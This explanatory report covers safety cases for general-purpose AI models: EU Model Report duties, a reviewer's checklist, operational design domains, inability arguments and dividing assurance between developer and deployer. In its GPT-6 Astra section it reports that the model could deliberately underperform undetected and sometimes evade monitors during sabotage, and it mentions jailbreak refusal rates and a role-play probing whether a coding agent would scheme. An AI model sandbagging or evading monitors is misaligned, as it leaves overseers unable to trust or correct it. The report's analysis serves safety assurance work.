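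They also praised the case as "unusually explicit" about its argument, its dependence on test results and some of its own weak points. The praise is deserved, since reviewers can only ask what deployment Y is if the developer has written a claim that refers to it. They were unsure whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on a release or had published it as research. They judged it by the standard for a release decision, and the missing definitions matter less if it was only research.

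### Expected use in an EU Model Report

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* has a Safety and Security chapter for models with systemic risk, which are broadly the most capable ones. Under the July 2025 text, a signatory normally gives the EU's AI Office a Model Report by the time it puts such a model on the market. Several entries concern use:

- how people have used the model and how the provider expects them to use it, including to develop, oversee or evaluate models
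- the provider's assumptions about how people will use the model and build it into AI systems, with the uncertainties
- why the provider considers the systemic risks acceptable, and the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which this justification would no longer hold

The chapter's definition of use includes use by the provider, so a signatory would have to describe an internal deployment too. These entries go further than the Code's documentation form, where a provider can describe its restrictions instead of its intended uses.

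If the chapter applied to the assistant's provider, the provider could report the 62%, 30% and 8% split as past use and explain whether it expects the split to last. It might add that its justification would fail if the excluded share passed 10% or if customers connected the model to laboratory equipment. The provider would have to update the report if either happened, or if a material change in use or integration seriously weakened the justification. For its most capable models, it would also send an update at least every six months, with some exceptions.

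The provider doesn't expressly have to prove that use will stay within the limits it assumes. It has to monitor the model after release, and one suggested method is to collect information about breaches of its use restrictions and the incidents that follow. Signatories must take the suggested methods into account but need not adopt every one. The chapter also lists usage restrictions among the ways to deal with an unacceptable risk, so a provider could forbid a dangerous use, count the ban as part of its justification and collect little information on how often people ignore it. The AI Office should ask for the number of breaches whenever a justification depends on a ban.

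The Model Report covers only systemic risks, such as help with biological weapons or loss of control over a model. A drug missing from a discharge letter would normally be too small a problem to count as a systemic risk, so the hospital can't expect the report to cover it.

### A reviewer's checklist

SCSC advises reviewers to make sure that they understand an argument before they attack it, and to audit the evidence as well as the reasoning. A reviewer who has got that far can look for these signs that a statement of intended use carries more weight than its evidence allows:

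- **The uses disappear on the way up.** The tests cover four tasks, but the top claim is that "the assistant is safe".
- **A context box contains a sentence that could be false.** "Office staff use the assistant to draft letters" is a claim about behaviour and needs evidence, or at least the label of an assumption.
- **The only evidence of compliance is a rule.** An acceptable use policy shows what the provider forbids. To show what people do, the provider needs a sample of conversations, a tested filter or restricted access.
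- **The provider's own data contradict an assumption.** Ask for the latest usage figures before accepting any sentence that begins "Users will".
- **Nobody can confirm an assumption.** If the case relies on customers to check the output, it should name the customers and explain how the provider will find out whether they do.
- **The deployment has a label instead of a description.** For words such as "internal", "professional" or "limited", ask how many people have access, to which tools, and who approves the system's actions.
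- **The claimed rate is lower than the tests could detect.** Divide three by the number of tests without a serious error. The result is roughly the highest rate that the tests leave open.
- **The evidence comes from another system.** Check the model version, the standing instructions, the filters and the tools against those that users will get.
- **Two pieces of evidence share a blind spot.** If one classifier both blocks excluded requests and counts them in the logs, a request that it doesn't recognise will get through and never appear in the count.
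- **The case has no end date.** Ask which change in the model, the users or the share of unlisted use would make the provider withdraw it.

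## Arguing for safety when the uses cannot be listed

In the calculation for the invented assistant, nearly all the serious errors came from uses outside its provider's list. A longer list would help only a little, because people keep finding new uses. The provider could instead rely on the model's surroundings for safety, describe operating conditions as makers of driverless vehicles do, show that certain severe harms can't happen under any use, or share the safety argument with the companies that build on its model.

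### Harm that depends on what the model cannot see

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can answer a safety question about a model without specifying a context. One of their examples is phishing. A phishing email might warn an employee about an urgent deadline and ask them to open an attachment, as many legitimate emails do. The harm is in the attachment, which the model writing the email has no access to, so a developer could reliably prevent phishing emails only by making the model refuse to write emails.

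Someone producing disinformation can likewise ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading framing afterwards. Students who cheat don't have to mention that the essay is homework. In each case the user decides what context to give the model, so better training can't supply what the user leaves out.

This is also a problem for a statement of intended use. The first of the assistant's four listed uses is drafting letters, and a phishing email fits that description. A provider that promises a low rate of harm "if use stays inside the list" has to account for misuse that looks like a listed use.

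Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences against misuse, such as email scanners and blacklists of web addresses, to be outside the model. A company that hosts a model can also monitor accounts, which is easier than judging single requests because an analyst can look at hundreds of queries together. Narayanan and Kapoor would keep red teaming, in which testers act as attackers, but mainly as an early warning of new things attackers can do.

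Their claim is mostly about misuse. They accept that it makes sense to study models themselves to measure how often they give wrong legal or medical advice, and that some content, such as sexual images of children, is harmful however it is used. They originally treated intimate images made without consent as another exception, but withdrew this after a reader pointed out that the model can't determine who consented. Developers can still block all nudity because this sacrifices little of a model's usefulness, whereas blocking all emails would sacrifice far too much.

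Some dangerous abilities, however, are present wherever the model is used. A fraudster can write a phishing email without help, but few people can find unknown flaws in well-defended computer systems. A model that finds them unaided gives that skill to anyone who obtains it. *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (Cullen O'Keefe, 2024) replied to the essay that some safety measures belong at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its deployment, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful.

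Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that even this skill does damage only where defences are weak. They also recommend comparing the risk a model adds with the risk from existing tools, and by that comparison a model could still add a great deal of risk. In 2024 they judged that open models that detect software vulnerabilities added little risk. That judgement was based on the models of the time, so it is weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

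OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, partly supports each side. OpenAI trained the model to refuse forbidden requests for help with hacking. It also makes the model refuse a wider range of requests from accounts it considers higher risk. The model could not get an account's risk rating from a single message, so the company has to supply it.

### An operational design domain for general AI

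If safety depends on context, a provider can try to write the context down. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) proposed doing this with an operational design domain like those used in automated driving. The security firm Trail of Bits published the paper in March 2023, and it appeared on a preprint site in June 2026. Its examples are models from around the time of first publication, such as GPT-3 and Bard.

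Khlaaf argues that without such a domain, general models have so many applications that assessing their risks is "intractable". Aviation authorities approve specific aircraft designs against specific requirements and have no procedure for approving a generic vehicle. Khlaaf sees no reason to start with the generic case in AI. Each intended use should have its own risk assessment.

The proposed domain has five categories:

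- the application, such as health, law or finance
- users and agents, including the people whom the output concerns and anyone who checks it
- the vector, meaning the part of the system through which a hazard arises, such as training data, source code or an interface
- protected characteristics, such as race, disability or language
- assets, such as data, money or staff

Assessors go through the categories and record each hazard with its source, trigger and possible effect. They rate its severity from 1 (catastrophic) to 4 and its frequency from A (frequent) to E (improbable), choose a mitigation, and then rate the hazard again. One of Khlaaf's examples is a skin cancer classifier whose training data leaves out some groups, so it may miss cancers on non-white skin. This hazard gets a rating of 2B (critical and probable).

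Here are two invented hazards for the letting agency's repair assistant:

| Field | Missed gas leak | Leaked appointment |
|---|---|---|
| Source | System design | System implementation |
| Hazard | The assistant treats a report of gas as an ordinary repair. | The assistant reveals when a neighbour will be out. |
| Trigger | A tenant writes in Polish about "a smell of bad eggs". | Someone asks when the plumber is visiting the flat upstairs. |
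| Application | Housing | Housing |
| Users and agents | Tenant. Nobody checks the reply before the tenant reads it. | Neighbour, as the subject of the data |
| Vector | Input data | Interface to the plumber's calendar |
| Protected characteristic | Language | None |
| Assets | The building | Data |
| Possible effect | Explosion | Burglary |
| First rating | 1D (catastrophic, remote) | 3C (major, occasional) |
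| Mitigation | Give the emergency number whenever a tenant mentions a smell, in every language that tenants use | Show each tenant only their own appointments |

This exercise would help the agency's software firm notice hazards such as the calendar one, which is easy to overlook when the use is described as "report a repair and arrange a visit". Khlaaf's list of applications doesn't include "Housing", but the paper encourages assessors to add their own. The ratings are guesses. Khlaaf leaves estimating likelihoods to future research, because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns.

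The repair assistant's domain is a much weaker boundary than a driverless shuttle's. A person assigns the labels "housing" and "tenant", and the assistant has no instrument that detects when a conversation has stopped being about housing.

Assessing each use separately also requires a complete list of uses, which nobody can write for a general-purpose assistant. Khlaaf would presumably reply that a provider shouldn't deploy a model for uses that nobody has assessed, which is roughly the attitude aircraft regulators take. That position is consistent, but it is a reason not to release a general-purpose assistant rather than a way to show that one is safe.

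### Deriving the domain from data

Even for a narrow system, engineers sometimes can't specify the operating domain in advance, because conditions such as wind and visibility interact in complicated ways. In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026), Christensen, Köster and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center derive the domain from recorded conditions instead. They tested the method on artificial data and a real aviation problem.

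Each record is a point whose coordinates are measurements, such as altitude and speed. The method gives every point known to lie inside the domain a score that fades with distance. A new condition at distance *d* from such a point, with each measurement suitably scaled, scores exp(−*d*²/2), which is 1 at the point itself and close to 0 far away. The scores from all the points then combine into one:

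combined score = 1 − (1 − score 1) × (1 − score 2) × … × (1 − score *N*)

The new condition is inside the domain if its combined score reaches a threshold. Suppose a drone meets weather at distance 1 from one recorded flight and 1.5 from another. These distances give scores of 0.61 and 0.32, and the combined score is 1 − 0.39 × 0.68, or about 0.73. With a threshold of 0.7, the drone may fly. The engineers set the threshold using further records from inside the domain and a limit on how many of them the method may wrongly exclude. They also need to check any records known to lie outside the domain. If an outside record scores too high, the method reduces the influence of the point that contributes most to that score, and repeats this until every outside record scores low enough.

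Open-ended language has a few dimensions of this kind, such as the length of a conversation or the number of steps an assistant takes without approval, but they describe very little of what makes an answer dangerous. Embeddings, which represent messages as long lists of numbers and place similar texts near each other, can also miss differences that affect safety. "Can I take two of these tablets?" and "Can I take twelve of these tablets?" would probably be close together, and identical messages from a pharmacist and a frightened parent would have the same embedding.

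An embedding also comes from a trained model. Christensen and colleagues exclude neural networks that detect unfamiliar conditions, because such a detector would need its own safety assurance and its own operational design domain. Unlike the weather, a user can also rephrase a request to get past a threshold.

A provider could use rules instead of distances. *Constraint-Driven Context Engineering* (2026) proposes stating a field's technical, legal and institutional constraints explicitly, in a form an AI system can use. For example, the repair assistant might have a rule never to suggest work on a gas appliance. Its developers can test that rule with a few hundred messages, but they can't test "housing" that way. However, the proposal is meant for systems in specific fields, which the paper contrasts with general-purpose chat applications.

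The provider of the general assistant could still set firm limits that don't depend on the topic. It could restrict accounts to adults, keep the assistant from making payments, and stop it after 20 actions unless the user approves more. These limits wouldn't improve its advice about chest pain, but they would restrict what it can do by itself when something goes wrong.

### Ruling out a severe harm under every use

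A provider that can't list the uses of its model may still be able to list the catastrophes it wants to rule out. If it can show that the model can't cause one of them in any setting, it can rule that one out without knowing what people use the model for.

The arithmetic supports this, because the assistant's overall error rate was a weighted average of the rates for each use, and an average can't be higher than its largest part. If no use has a rate of harm above *r*, the overall rate is at most *r*, whatever share of the total each use makes up. This limit is too loose to be useful for ordinary errors. The highest rate for any use was one in 100, which gives a ceiling of 10,000 serious errors a day, while the calculated total was 1,162. For a rare catastrophe, a ceiling close to zero would be enough.

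Buhl and colleagues (2024) sketched one of the early proposals in *Safety cases for frontier AI*. They defined the operating environment as widespread deployment, with many people using the system in open-ended ways. The safety case's claim was that the system could not cause serious harm even if it tried, and they divided this claim into "red lines" that the system's capabilities did not cross. They did not claim that the sketch was sufficient, even for near-future systems.

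Shortly afterwards, *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans et al., 2024) worked out such an argument for cyberattacks. The developer identifies ways a model could contribute to an attack, derives test tasks that stand in for them, specifies the test conditions, and argues from the results that the model lacks the dangerous ability.

Testers can only search for the worst use, and a search that finds nothing may have missed it. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, doubt how strong an argument that a model is unable to cause serious harm can be when nobody fully understands the model. Lee and colleagues give an example of an even stronger claim, that the system is incapable of serious harm "regardless of how it is modified or used". They place it beside a claim that training makes the system refuse forbidden instructions in tested scenarios. A model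 may well be able to do what it refuses to do, and further training can remove the refusal, so the claim about refusal does little to support the claim about inability.

Developers can no longer make an inability argument about cyber harm for the strongest models. Under its own safety framework, OpenAI rates a model Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, the company wrote that it could not rule out this level, which was enough to defeat a claim of inability. OpenAI confirmed in its *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of the release, that Astra was its first model to reach the level.

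In December the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) said its results supported OpenAI's Critical rating for both GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, as Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. AISI writes in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that it had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so its results don't describe the public versions. That was the right condition for testing a claim of inability, which is about what a model can do without safeguards. Nobody can now make that claim about these two models and cyber harm, though a developer might still make it for a weaker model or a different harm.

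OpenAI is left to argue that the two Astra models stay safe under the worst plausible use. It relies on several layers of protection, including training against jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to break its rules), better alignment, and monitoring of all external use in which Astra works with tools. In OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

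That is a large improvement, but an average over a set of tests doesn't show the worst case. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have a 1 − 0.915¹⁰, or about 59%, chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and monitoring may catch a persistent attacker long before the tenth. But in tests that pushed Astra to evade its monitors, OpenAI found that the model could deliberately underperform without being detected and could sometimes get past the monitors while carrying out sabotage. It also found that Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol overall.

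An argument from safeguards requires part of the written statement that the inability argument made unnecessary. The developer has to state who has access, which safeguards are on, and how it protects the model's parameters from theft. It can describe these deployment conditions without listing any tasks.

Even a successful argument of this kind covers only harms that somebody has named. No developer can show that a language model is unable to leave a drug out of a discharge letter. Developers who use these arguments could fairly reply that they never meant to cover such errors, but then someone else has to deal with them.

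### Dividing the argument between developer and deployer

The hospital could argue about its wards and the developer about its model, since each knows its own part. McDermid and colleagues call the developer's part "upstream" safety and the deployer's part "downstream" safety. They sketch a modular safety case in which an argument about the general-purpose model connects to separate arguments about models for a specific purpose, about the wider system, and about ethics. *A modular risk concept for complex systems* (2025) describes such a case as a set of modules and the interfaces between them, with claims that include guarantees and assumptions.

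For discharge letters, the developer might guarantee that at most 6% of summaries omit an essential point, assuming the hospital uses version 4 with the standard filters and doesn't train it further. The hospital would show that these assumptions hold on its wards, and then argue that its doctors catch enough of the omissions.

The car industry's safety standard, ISO 26262, already lets a supplier analyse a part as a "safety element out of context", before anyone knows which car it will go into. McDermid and colleagues have found this difficult. One of them advised on a flat electric motor. A car might have one at each wheel, one at each front wheel and a single one at the back, or motors for the rear wheels only. Analysing every arrangement was more complex than analysing an actual design. A language model can be used in far more ways than a motor.

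McDermid and colleagues suggest narrowing the gap by passing on information about how the model fails. The developer would use its tests to describe the ways in which the model departs from what people intended. Each deployer would then ask what those departures could do in its own setting. Chemical engineers have long used short prompts for this kind of question, and they adapt fairly easily to a discharge letter:

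- omission: a drug is missing
- commission: the letter includes a drug that the patient never took
- too much: the dose is ten times too high
- other than: the letter names a different drug with a similar name

The developer should give an error rate for each kind of failure where it can, along with the model version, the languages and the type of document it tested. The hospital also needs to know which safeguards the developer's results depend on, and to be warned before the model changes. The hospital should tell the developer what it uses the model for, how many letters it drafts, what tools it has connected, whether it has modified the model, and which errors reached patients.

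Little of this happens yet. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), Stephen Barrett, Robin Bloomfield and colleagues, some of whom had reviewed Google DeepMind's safety case, tried out the customer's role. A team of four played the staff of an invented company whose robots work next to people. The company wanted its programmers to use a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5, and the team looked for evidence that the agent would not scheme against the company.

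The team hoped to use DeepMind's case as a ready-made component, but could not resolve serious doubts about its relevance. They also could not make a case for general use across the company, so they limited the agent to the product development team, widened the system under study to include the company's checks on its code, and added controls. They still lacked evidence that the new controls worked, so instead of deciding to deploy the agent, they made the smaller decision to invest in more controls and testing. Stephen Barrett and colleagues conclude that customers would benefit from safety cases for the general-purpose component, and that developers don't currently provide them. The exercise was a 12-week role-play, so it shows where real customers might get stuck but not how often they do.

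Even with good information, a safety argument divided between developer and deployer can fail. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) points out that companies that modify a model can make it more capable or weaken its safeguards, sometimes without meaning to. The original developer's results may no longer apply, though both companies might keep citing them. The argument can also fail if a deployer uses a second copy of the same model to check the first. McDermid and colleagues warn that models with the same origin or training data are likely to share limitations, so the second copy may miss the first one's errors.

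Other harms are too widespread for any single deployer to see. If thousands of products depend on one model, a bad update could affect all of them at once, and each deployer's safety case would cover only its own share of the damage. McDermid and colleagues propose that national AI regulators look at failures that cross sectors, such as every transport booking system failing simultaneously, while existing regulators handle uses within their own fields.

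The size of the deployer also matters. A hospital may have a safety team, but the letting agency doesn't and would have to rely on the software firm that sold it the repair assistant.

### How the four compare

| Approach | What it needs from a written statement of use | Which harms it covers | Who does the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look for safety in the context | A description of the setting for each safety question. A list of tasks won't separate honest use from misuse. | Misuse that looks like ordinary use | Email providers, online platforms and companies that host models |
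| Define an operational design domain | Uses, users and limits, precise enough for someone to check | Errors and other hazards in each assessed use | Whoever assesses the use, often the deployer |
| Rule out severe harm under every use | No tasks. If the argument relies on safeguards, it needs conditions of access and protection. | A few severe harms that the developer has named | The developer and outside testers |
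| Divide the argument | Assumptions from the developer and a full statement of use from each deployer | Errors in described deployments, and severe harms if the developer's part covers them | Both, with most of the detailed work falling on deployers |

A provider can combine these approaches. The provider of the invented assistant could base its argument about help with cyberattacks on its safeguards, give business customers failure rates for their own safety cases, and monitor accounts for fraud. It would still lack an argument for the permitted but unlisted uses of its consumer product. Most errors in those uses occur when the assistant handles an honest request badly, with undramatic results. An argument about catastrophes doesn't cover these errors, which are also too varied for an operational design domain, and the consumer product has no separate deployer to make the other half of a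 divided argument.
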